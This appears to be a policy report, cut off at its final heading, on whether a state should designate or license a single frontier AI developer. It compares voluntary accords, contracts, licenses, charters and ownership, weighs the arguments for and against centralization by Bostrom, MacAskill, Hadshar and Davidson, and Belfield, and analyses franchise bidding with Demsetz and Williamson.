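# Designating or Licensing a Single Frontier AI Developer: State Powers, Binding Terms and Independence

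## What it means to designate or license one AI developer

Designating or licensing a single AI developer means letting one company or body build the most advanced AI systems on terms that a state sets. As of December 2026, no state is known to have done this. The idea has circulated in Washington since at least 2024, when a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Since then the US government has signed contracts with several developers, forced one of them to suspend access to its newest models for some weeks, and obtained voluntary safety promises from six companies. These actions give the state some influence over developers but do not grant any of them an exclusive position.

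### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company or body that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one. Designation is a state's formal choice of a named developer for a role that others do not hold, as when a legislature passes a law naming one company as builder of the government's most advanced models. (News reports of 2026 often use the word in nearly the opposite sense: in March the Pentagon "designated" Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military work.)

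A license is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as broadcasting on a radio frequency. It comes with conditions, and the state can withdraw it. Under an exclusive license, only one developer has this permission. For example, a state might let a single laboratory train models above some threshold of computing power and prohibit all others from doing so. Designation alone is less restrictive, since a designated developer may still have rivals.

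In a public-private partnership, a private company does the work over a long period and the state shares the funding, the risk or the control. India's national AI program comes close to this. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes it as supporting domestic AI companies with public money and access to computing power. Nationalization is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state, as would happen if the US government took over all of OpenAI's shares. Kalash uses the word more broadly, for equity stakes, subsidies, security vetoes and dependence on government purchases, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. In that sense, the word covers both a 1 percent shareholding and an outright seizure. "Soft nationalization" is a better name for control that the state gains without ownership.

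### Six degrees of state involvement

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes government control as a matter of degree, and the most extreme case is a single project under direct state control. The table sorts the possibilities by how much the state can command.

| Form of involvement | What the state can command | Where that power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing by right; officials can ask, publicize and threaten new rules | A company that breaks its word pays mainly in reputation |
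| Contracts | Whatever the company signed, for the work the state pays for | The company can refuse the terms and sell to others |
| Licensing of many firms | Conditions on everyone in the activity, with inspection and suspension | The state can stop a firm but cannot make it build anything |
| Exclusive license | The same conditions, plus the exclusion of all rivals | Withdrawal halts the whole activity, so the threat is costly to carry out |
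| State-chartered company | The company's purpose, powers and board structure, through its founding law | Managers run it from day to day, and a new charter takes new legislation |
| Full ownership | Management, budget and the choice of what to build | Laws that bind the state itself; skilled staff can still leave |

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The United States, where several frontier developers compete, falls mostly in the first two rows. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), lists four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models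 during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and to keep an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. An independent external auditor then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

The accord gives the government no role in any of this. It establishes no government-appointed auditor and specifies no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out; the signatories will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. On legislation, the accord states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. President Biden also obtained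 voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when the models were far weaker.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). At the meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not consider new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of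 breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

That same week the Force's leaders told the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The Force's members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission, for example, can take companies to court. But the Force itself had announced no rule that a developer could break.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House account of a later meeting with the six signatories, held on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and the account mentions no penalty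 for missing them.

Some officials see the Force partly as a substitute for legislation. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* quotes Michael as saying on November 4 that the Force would soon publish all the laws and regulations that already apply to AI developers, and that the alternative was "535 legislators" writing a rule that could kill the industry. Congress may try to legislate anyway. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats after the November elections. But Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A licensing statute therefore looks unlikely soon, and a statute that named a developer of Trump's choosing would have to pass a Congress his opponents control.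 Contracts and executive orders face neither obstacle, yet press coverage up to early December shows no designation, exclusive contract or charter for any frontier developer.

### Contracts and improvised commands

The US government has contracted with several AI firms at once. In July 2025, the Pentagon brought in Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, its internal AI portal offered Google's Gemini, Musk's Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

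Both the customer and the supplier can ask for terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that seldom declines an instruction. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

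Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a government and an AI developer do not agree on terms. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A month later, the Pentagon issued a supply-chain designation that ended Anthropic's military contracts and also barred other defense contractors from using its technology in their Pentagon work. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account based on Reuters and Al Jazeera, a California judge struck down a parallel designation in August, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's by two votes to one on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13.

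Officials have also found ways to command without any contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal talks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount. They cite two legal scholars who consider this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. The episode also complicates the table. A government with only voluntary promises on paper managed to do what a licensing authority does, that is, to stop a product, though it did so without published criteria. (An executive order of the same month set up a review of new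 models before release, but a voluntary one.)

### Licenses, charters and ownership

The United States has no comparable example of licensing frontier developers. The nearest equivalents are state laws in California and New York, which require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and an Illinois law that will soon require them to hire independent auditors. A developer that ignores these duties breaks the law, but it does not need permission to begin training.

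Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. The Super Intelligence Force may let AI companies create a self-regulatory organization, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and nearly a century of securities law supports it. The objection seems right, because an industry body with no statute behind it can expel a member but can't stop it from training models. This is the difference between the first and third rows of the table.

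An exclusive license would need one thing more, a ban on everyone else, and that is probably the harder half to write and enforce.

Under a charter, a legislature instead creates the body it wants. The business scholar Sung-jae Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Henry Ford bid in 1921 for the government's factories and a lease of its dam at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and the Tennessee Valley Authority later brought the region's electric power under public control. The authority belongs to the federal government, so it fits partly in each of the last two rows, but a state can also charter a company with private shareholders. Private ownership can continue alongside close state involvement, at least in theory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more corporations, with shareholders from many countries and protection against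 seizure, develop AGI within a government framework or a public-private partnership.

Some writers advocate full state ownership. Ackerman (2026), for example, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs cannot be allowed to hold what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer responds to such calls in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution has brought the same case for central management in the name of safety, jobs or security. A state can also direct a company without owning it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel companies to serve national defense, might be enough to bring AGI development under direct government control.

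### The four ties

A state can bind a developer in four ways. It can grant a license, appoint or veto board members, write entrenched terms (legal terms deliberately made harder to change than an ordinary law or contract clause), or put in money through funding, purchases or shares.

A state can separate its financial interest in a developer from its control over it. Kalash wants a small stake held in a separate public fund with hardly any control, so voting rights would be capped or suspended and the fund would have no board seats unless independent trustees filled them. A golden share is a special share that gives the state control by letting it veto listed decisions, however small its financial stake. Kim reports that some advocates want one for cases where AI threatens public safety.

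When a state has several ties to a developer, one can make up for the weaknesses of another. A government may never withdraw the only license because doing so is so drastic, but its director on the board can object to individual decisions. Combining ties can also do harm. A state that both licenses the developer and owns a large block of its shares loses money when it enforces the license conditions.

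### Capture and political control

Capture occurs when a company influences the public decisions that should constrain it so that they serve its own interests. Ramzanali and Lenhart point to a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, which would have overridden state disclosure and incident-reporting laws and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. The bill would be a fair example of capture if Congress had passed it at Anthropic's urging. But it is a leaked draft, parts of which Anthropic has promised to rewrite, so it is evidence only of an attempt at influence.

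Political control is the reverse, where officeholders use the state's ties to the developer to direct it toward their own ends, for instance by threatening to revoke its license unless its models stop criticizing the government. Independence is the developer's ability to follow its published mandate despite pressure from officeholders, owners or customers, while remaining accountable for how it does so. A developer would show independence if it kept a published ban on some military use when its biggest customer wanted the ban lifted, and then defended that decision before a court or legislature.

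Having only one developer could make capture worse because officials could no longer check one company's safety claims against another's or move work elsewhere. The technical knowledge, most of the experts and the systems that public agencies rely on would all be in the same firm. Once the state had spent money it could not recover, the firm could demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

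Political control could also get worse. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it had other customers, and it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. A sole licensee that made a similar refusal would risk losing its right to operate at all. But the Pentagon could do without Claude partly because it had Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and a sole supplier would be much harder to punish. The government and the company would depend on each other, and which danger is greater depends on which of them can hold out longer. They may also strike a bargain in which the company gets protection from rivals and officials get compliant models.

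The evidence on this point is mostly judgment. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of a harmful and lasting political order as high under a US national project and middling under light regulation, but the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under the national project and high under light regulation. Its national project is a race led by the government itself, with no separate company that might resist. A company with its own mandate and board might do better, but protecting it from officeholders would also make it harder to correct. Long fixed terms for directors, for example, would shield the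 developer both from a president who wants favors and from a legislature that has caught it breaking its obligations.

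## The case for and against having a single developer

People who favor a single developer mostly want it to have time for safety work. A developer with close rivals loses ground whenever it stops to test a model properly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a situation in which AI systems reach some critical level of ability and the leading developer wants to pause while its safety staff add safeguards. If others are close behind, pausing may let the least cautious of them take the lead. With only one developer in the country, no domestic rival can overtake it.

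A single developer could also use the computing power that several now divide among themselves, so it should advance faster and get further ahead of foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones. Speeding up now could therefore make it easier to slow down later, because a developer that is far ahead can pause and lose only part of its lead.

Suppose, for example, that the best American developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the nearest Chinese one. If it pauses for more than three months, the American rival overtakes it. Under an exclusive license, it could pause for up to nine months before losing the lead, and pooled computing power might extend that to twelve. But if a Chinese spy copies the model on the first day of the pause, the lead shrinks to almost nothing, even with only one American developer.

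The case for a single developer also depends on good security. A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough chips can use them to run the model. With five developers, there are five sets of defenses to maintain instead of one, and an attacker needs to get through only the weakest.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that an AGI project should have at least a short monopoly, to give it "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems would rapidly speed up further AI progress. He thinks a developer would gain a great deal from being able to pause occasionally, even if only for some months. A monopolist could also ban especially dangerous uses and prioritize applications with less military or commercial value.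 To get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept in exchange for a developer that can stop and start.

MacAskill's project is international, though. Member countries would ban frontier training outside it and could restrain one another, although the United States would still have a majority on ordinary questions. He thinks most of the gains come from combining the monopoly with a limit on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A state that licensed one national developer would get the monopoly without that limit. MacAskill calls his view tentative, and concentration of power is one of his main hesitations when he compares the project with well-regulated private companies.

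### Racing, security and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the same steps in the 2024 Forethought note on a single Western project and found most of them weaker than they seem. Removing domestic rivals reduces racing at home, but perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. A merger would also lose the benefits of rivalry. Competitors look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

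Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos model in 2026 fits this milder view of competition. The company had several rivals but still judged the model too powerful for immediate public release, as Thierer recounts for the R Street Institute. But a company that delays a release can keep using the model internally and training the next one, so the delay was much less than the pause MacAskill has in mind.

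The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do so more efficiently, in which case the American lead would stay the same or shrink. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could slow the American project. China could also try to slow it, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Even if the lead grew, a government that had merged its AI industry to beat China would struggle to explain why the project should now stop. This is probably the strongest of Hadshar and Davidson's points against the breathing-space argument, because a longer lead improves safety only if someone is willing to use it to slow down or stop.

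A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses were ready. Each additional project adds another security system that can fail. Other weaknesses grow with the total number of staff and buildings, so a single project that became larger than the companies it replaced combined could be more exposed than they were. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without choosing a single developer.

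Centralizing would therefore help mainly against weaker thieves. A criminal group that could break into the worst-defended of five companies might well fail against one well-defended project. But China, the thief that matters most to the American lead, has the means to keep trying and would have more reason to try once everything was in one place.

For Hadshar and Davidson, the deciding issue is concentration of power. They argue that a single project would have more resources than any one company does now, and that no other Western developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have little commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse access to them. Future systems could greatly extend what people are able to do, so those with poor access would lose real influence. The project would also be closer to the government,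 because officials, including the president, have limited attention and would not have to divide it among several developers. They think this would make a coup more likely, including one that uses AI.

Their conclusion that centralizing is probably net bad depends on several judgments, which they list. The conclusion might be wrong if only a central project could be made secure, if regulation had no real chance of easing the domestic race, or if China lacked the chips to keep up. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend, at under 10 percent, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept nearly all of their analysis and still want a single developer, provided that the developer really would pause. They think how well either arrangement is designed matters much more than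 whether there is one project or several.

### Rivals and internal checks

A single project could have checks built into it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether to centralize, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse recommends risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, a protected channel for dissent among technical staff, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. She also proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Hadshar and Davidson suggest further limits, such as on the project's right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies.

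Hadshar and Davidson still consider all such checks weaker than rival projects, because rivals have their own incentive to compete. Google wants OpenAI's customers whatever OpenAI or the government decides, whereas a board's veto lasts only as long as people with enough power choose to respect it. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that comes close to explaining what, concretely, would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful.

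Competitors are a somewhat weaker check than this comparison with auditors suggests. They can examine a model once it is on sale, but they see almost nothing of what another company trains and uses in private, where an auditor with a right of entry might catch a problem early. They also have little reason to complain about a shortcut that all of them are taking. Their advantage is that they are harder to remove than auditors. A state can have both checks if it has several developers, but only auditors if it has one.

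### An allied public-private partnership

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, thinks that who owns the projects matters as much as how many there are. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a partnership with private companies. He ranks this against a project run by large technology companies and one run by a single state. The ranks are his own judgments, with 1 as the best.

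| Property | Private project | National project | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The national project does badly at preventing a race and keeping the peace because other countries would fear what one government might do with advanced AI, and might respond by racing to develop it themselves or by making threats. A single developer under a purely national license could easily provoke the same fear, even if it had private shareholders.

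The partnership would grow in five phases. First, governments would agree on funding, partners and location, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since customers will already have ordered the current one. Second, they would build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it as a pilot, with strict testing and security strong enough to keep out foreign spies. Third, if the pilot succeeds, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation of chips, deciding roughly every one or two years whether to continue. Fourth, the remaining private and national developers would join. Fifth, the partnership would make agreements with adversaries, who would stay outside it but could inspect it or receive evidence that it was not hiding training runs. The US government would probably make the final decisions throughout, while allies and companies could object or leave.

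Belfield would bring private developers into the partnership without banning them from frontier training. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, for a set period. Once the partnership had the next generation, it could resell the older chips to licensed companies. Developers outside it could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* raises the possibility that a president could get a similar result by using the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train at the frontier, though the Act's reach is disputed.

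Exclusive access to the best chips would in effect be an exclusive license. It would be easier to enforce than a ban on training, because only a few firms can make the chips. But it would work slowly, because other developers could keep training in the data centers they already own until they could no longer compete with the partnership's newer equipment. If better algorithms made the newest chips less important, the partnership would lose its control over other developers altogether, and Belfield acknowledges that his proposals become much less compelling in that case.

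He also acknowledges that the partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, add bureaucracy, and leave less variety in how people build AI. He prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter aircraft program, in which Lockheed Martin is the lead contractor and several allied governments share the cost. That program has worked as a joint project under American leadership, but it is notorious for running late and over budget.

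### Bostrom's one-company and many-company forms

Bostrom's "open global investment" plan, in which private AI companies have shareholders from many countries, comes in two forms. In the one-company form, a government could outlaw unlicensed AGI projects and license only its chosen company. It could also subsidize that company, restrict rivals' access to chips, and waive antitrust enforcement while the company bought those rivals. The many-company form leaves out this help and looks much like the present market, but with broader ownership and stronger protection for investors.

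Bostrom leaves open whether a single developer would be better than several. If AGI is another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. But if its risks are unlike those of any earlier technology, its development may need close coordination, which rivalry would make harder. He adds that if one of several competing companies refuses to build a harmful but profitable product, a competitor may build it instead. A sole developer's refusal would have more effect, but so would its bad decisions.

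He more firmly prefers either form to nationalization. Corporate law and property rights are long established, whereas a state project would need new rules at a time of great strain. Private investors would pay much of the cost. The company and the government would each hold real power, which he likens to a dual veto, and the work would take place in civil society instead of under the security services. Rival countries could buy shares, which might make them slightly less eager to race, although he expects China to pursue its own projects anyway.

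Bostrom also thinks his model is fairer, and he supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If a share *p* of the world's people own something equally and everyone else owns none of it, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all Americans would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He puts world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is very unequal but slightly less so. This comparison is more relevant to profits than to control. In his own example, one class of shares has a thousand votes each and could go to the founders, so a handful of shareholders might still control a company that has millions of them.

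To win investors' trust, the US government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force out its foreign shareholders. The company might spread its data centers over several countries so that no single government could seize them all. The US government could still block unsafe products and even halt development, but protecting the company from seizure would also make it harder to discipline. This loss of leverage would matter more than it would with several developers, because the government could not turn to another one if it was dissatisfied.

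### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

The arguments above assume that a state chooses whether to have a single developer, but one may emerge anyway if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more could. The state would then choose only the terms. Water supply is the usual example of a natural monopoly, because laying a second set of pipes under the same streets would cost a great deal and supply very little extra water.

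Training a model is a fixed cost, like laying a utility's pipes. Suppose it costs *F* to train a frontier model and *c* to answer each query. One firm answering *Q* queries spends *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that split the same queries spend a total of 2*F* + *cQ*, because each trains its own model. If the two models are interchangeable, the second *F* is wasted however many queries there are, and frontier AI meets the test for a natural monopoly.

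Hadshar and Davidson point out that if revenues are more than double the cost of training, two firms can split them and each still cover its costs. If training costs $10 billion and customers pay $30 billion more than it costs to answer their queries, there is room for three firms. Three is probably too many, because competition would lower prices and shrink the $30 billion. On the other hand, real models are not interchangeable. Developers try different ideas, and the resulting innovation may be worth more than the cost of duplicated training. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect rising costs to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one.

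The cost of training frontier models has been rising steeply. In 2024, Belfield estimated that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million, with the price of the chips spread over their working life, and would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend held. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of this decade. Both forecasts extend past trends, and they differ so widely that it is hard to say how many companies will be able to afford a run.

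So far, several companies have been able to develop frontier AI. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, it could still use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so at least four American companies had recently been selling systems that a demanding customer wanted. Bostrom noted in 2025 that the leading private developers had raised the money they needed without going public. But he expected fewer private investors to have enough capital once costs reached hundreds of billions of dollars, at which point a stock-market listing would give a developer access to more capital.

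Frontier AI could be turning into a natural monopoly even though several firms survive. Investors may be funding several contenders because each hopes to own the eventual winner, in which case the number of firms mostly reflects how much the winner stands to gain. How often the lead changes hands would help show whether a monopoly is forming. If followers regularly overtake the leader, a head start with one generation of models gives little advantage in the next, and several firms should be able to last. A lead that kept growing would suggest the opposite, especially if the leader were using its own AI to speed up its research. Hadshar and Davidson take that danger seriously, and one of their remedies is to make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

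Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how much a monopolist can charge for being ahead, especially when they are close to the frontier. They also limit how long a sole licensee can pause and keep its lead. If foreign open-weight models trail by six months, a sole American licensee that pauses for a year will end the year behind a model that anyone can run, and no government can recall copies already on computers abroad.

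The case for natural monopoly is stronger for the equipment that developers depend on. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal describe AI chips and the machines that print them as monopolies or near-monopolies, and only a few companies can afford to build cloud computing at the necessary scale. A country could have five competing developers that all rely on one chip supplier.

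### Objections to any favored company

Thierer rejects government control of AI, whether the state owns a company outright, holds some of its shares or enters a profit-sharing partnership. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different products and business models, and constant turnover shows which ones work. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. An exclusive license would force them to make the largest of those decisions at the start. Thierer would rely on broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations instead.

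Crews (2026) makes a related case in *Welcome to the Machine*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He criticizes OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which calls for research funding, new institutions and closer cooperation between government and industry. He expects such measures to favor a handful of dominant firms and burden smaller ones with compliance work. He also expects them to create government machinery that a later administration could use to enforce its own ideology. Crews cites The Economist's observation that alarm about AI can make commercial sense for dominant firms. That concern is especially relevant to a single license, because the company most likely to receive one would profit from the argument that rivals are too dangerous to allow.

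These objections are more convincing about favoritism than about catastrophe. Crews believes that people discover, understand and contain risks through markets, with help from private insurance and contracts. That is plausible for most faulty products. But trial and error works only when people survive the errors, and those who want breathing space fear a mistake that nobody will be able to correct. Here too, much depends on how likely one thinks such a mistake is.

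Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal share the distrust of favored companies but want the state to do more. In September 2024, they argued in a piece for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that the United States does not have to rely on its leading AI companies and leave them unrestrained to beat China. A government with a sole supplier tends to pay more, and the supplier may withhold a critical service over a political disagreement. Their example is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite service during the war in Ukraine. Thierer and Crews would leave such problems largely to competition, but Sitaraman and Pascal argue that in a market with only a few large firms and no rules on its structure, those firms will abuse their position and stifle innovation.

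Sitaraman and Pascal would borrow their rules from the regulation of public utilities. Structural separation stops a company that controls essential infrastructure from also competing with the businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal, because a railroad that also sold coal could charge other sellers ruinous rates. In AI, the same principle would require chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers to be separate companies. Nondiscrimination rules would require each to serve all customers on equal terms. The government would also build data centers and models and hire people who understood them, so that it had an alternative when suppliers failed and could judge what it was buying. Sitaraman and Pascal would also restrict foreign ownership, the reverse of what Bostrom wants.

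Because these rules are meant to keep several developers in business, they provide no time for a pause. But a state could also apply some of them to a sole licensee, since utility regulation developed in industries where high concentration was likely. Hadshar and Davidson sketch something close to this, a central project that would do only pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This rule would separate training from selling, much as the old law separated railroads from coal, and customers would again have a choice of suppliers. But all those suppliers would depend on the central project, which would keep its best model to itself.

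## How a state can choose the developer

The way a state chooses a single developer affects who can win, how long the choice takes and whether the losers can overturn it.

### Five routes

A legislature can name a company in a statute or create a new one, as Congress did in 1962 with COMSAT, a private satellite company. The legislature needs enough votes to pass the law, but it doesn't have to publish criteria for its choice, and a company that loses out has few grounds to sue. One possible ground in the US is the Constitution's ban on laws that punish a named party without trial. The Russian security firm Kaspersky cited that ban when it challenged a 2017 law barring federal agencies from using its software, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge. Creating a company also leaves much of the choice for later, because someone must still appoint its managers and decide whose chips,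 staff and models it takes over. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how a centralized American project would bring in the other developers.

In a competitive tender, an agency publishes its requirements, scores the offers and signs a contract with the winner. Losing bidders in the United States can sue or protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, claiming that President Trump's hostility to its founder had influenced the award, and a judge halted the work. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether it had, because the White House limited what witnesses could tell him. In 2021 the Pentagon canceled the contract, and it later divided the work among four companies. Amazon's challenge was therefore effective, but the dispute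 lasted nearly two years, and developers can release several generations of AI models in that time.

A contest with elimination rounds lets the state support several developers at once, test what they build and drop the weakest. The state can judge working models instead of promises, which is an advantage because the product is hard to specify. The organizers usually both set the criteria and hear complaints.

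With a sole-source contract, an agency negotiates with only one company. American law allows this, for example, when only one supplier can do the work or the need is urgent, and the agency normally has to justify it in writing. Rivals can protest that they could also have done the work. This is the quickest route after an emergency, but it is also most likely to go wrong then. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government will ban private work on transformative AI and put trillions of dollars into its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028. They write that officials in that scenario would put together a hugely complex project at the last minute. Those officials would probably turn to whichever company was ahead at the time.

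A state can also choose a developer without announcing it. If officials give one company far more chips, electricity or classified data than its rivals, those rivals may be unable to keep up. The decision then belongs to whoever controls the resource, such as a ministry with a stock of chips or an intelligence agency that grants security clearances. The criteria may never become public, and rivals have no single decision to contest. American courts are especially reluctant to second-guess decisions about security clearances.

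### Bidding for a monopoly

Economists have long argued about whether an auction could replace regulation when only one firm will serve a market. Harold Demsetz proposed such an auction in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). Firms would compete for the right to be the monopolist, and the state would give the franchise to the firm that offered customers the lowest price, not the one that paid the treasury the most. With enough bidders and no collusion, the winning price should be close to the cost of production.

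Suppose three developers bid to supply a country with a model of a given standard, and serving a thousand queries costs them $10, $11 and $13 respectively. The cheapest has to beat only the second cheapest, so it wins with a bid just under $11 and makes a profit of almost $1 per thousand queries. The auction thus keeps the price well below what an unregulated monopolist could have charged.

Oliver Williamson objected, in a 1976 article on franchise bidding and cable television, that the winner has an advantage when the contract comes up for renewal. Experience running the service has cut its cost from $10 to $7, while the best rival, without that experience, still has a cost of $11. The winner bids just under $11 again, keeps the contract, and now makes almost $4. Customers receive none of the $3 saving.

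Bidders who expect this will bid lower for the first term. Suppose that any winner's cost would fall by $3, that both terms have the same number of queries, and that a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now. If the $11 firm won the first term, its cost would fall to $8, and it could expect to earn almost $2 in the second term against a rival at $10. It could therefore afford to bid as little as $9 for the first. To beat it, the cheapest firm would have to bid just under $9, losing about $1 in the first term before making almost $4 in the second. Customers would pay an average of about $10 instead of $11. But for the whole first term, the state would depend on a company that was selling below cost and had good reason to ask for better terms once its rivals had left.

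Williamson described a similar case in Oakland, California, where a company won the city's cable television franchise by offering a low price, then fell behind on construction and asked to renegotiate. The city accepted worse terms because it thought starting again would be even worse.

One remedy is to make the outgoing company hand over its equipment and know-how. With cable networks, this led to arguments over the value of used equipment. Model weights are easier to hand over in one respect, because anyone with the files can copy them at almost no cost. If a copy brought the rival's cost down to $8, the renewal price would fall to just under $8. But a developer that expects to give its improvements to a competitor has less reason to make them, and much of what its staff know is not in the files.

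Frontier AI also lacks the fixed product that Demsetz's auction needs. A city can compare bids to supply water by the price households would pay. A state that wants the best possible model, with safety testing that nobody yet knows how to do, has to score bids on several criteria and decide how much each counts.

### South Korea's contest

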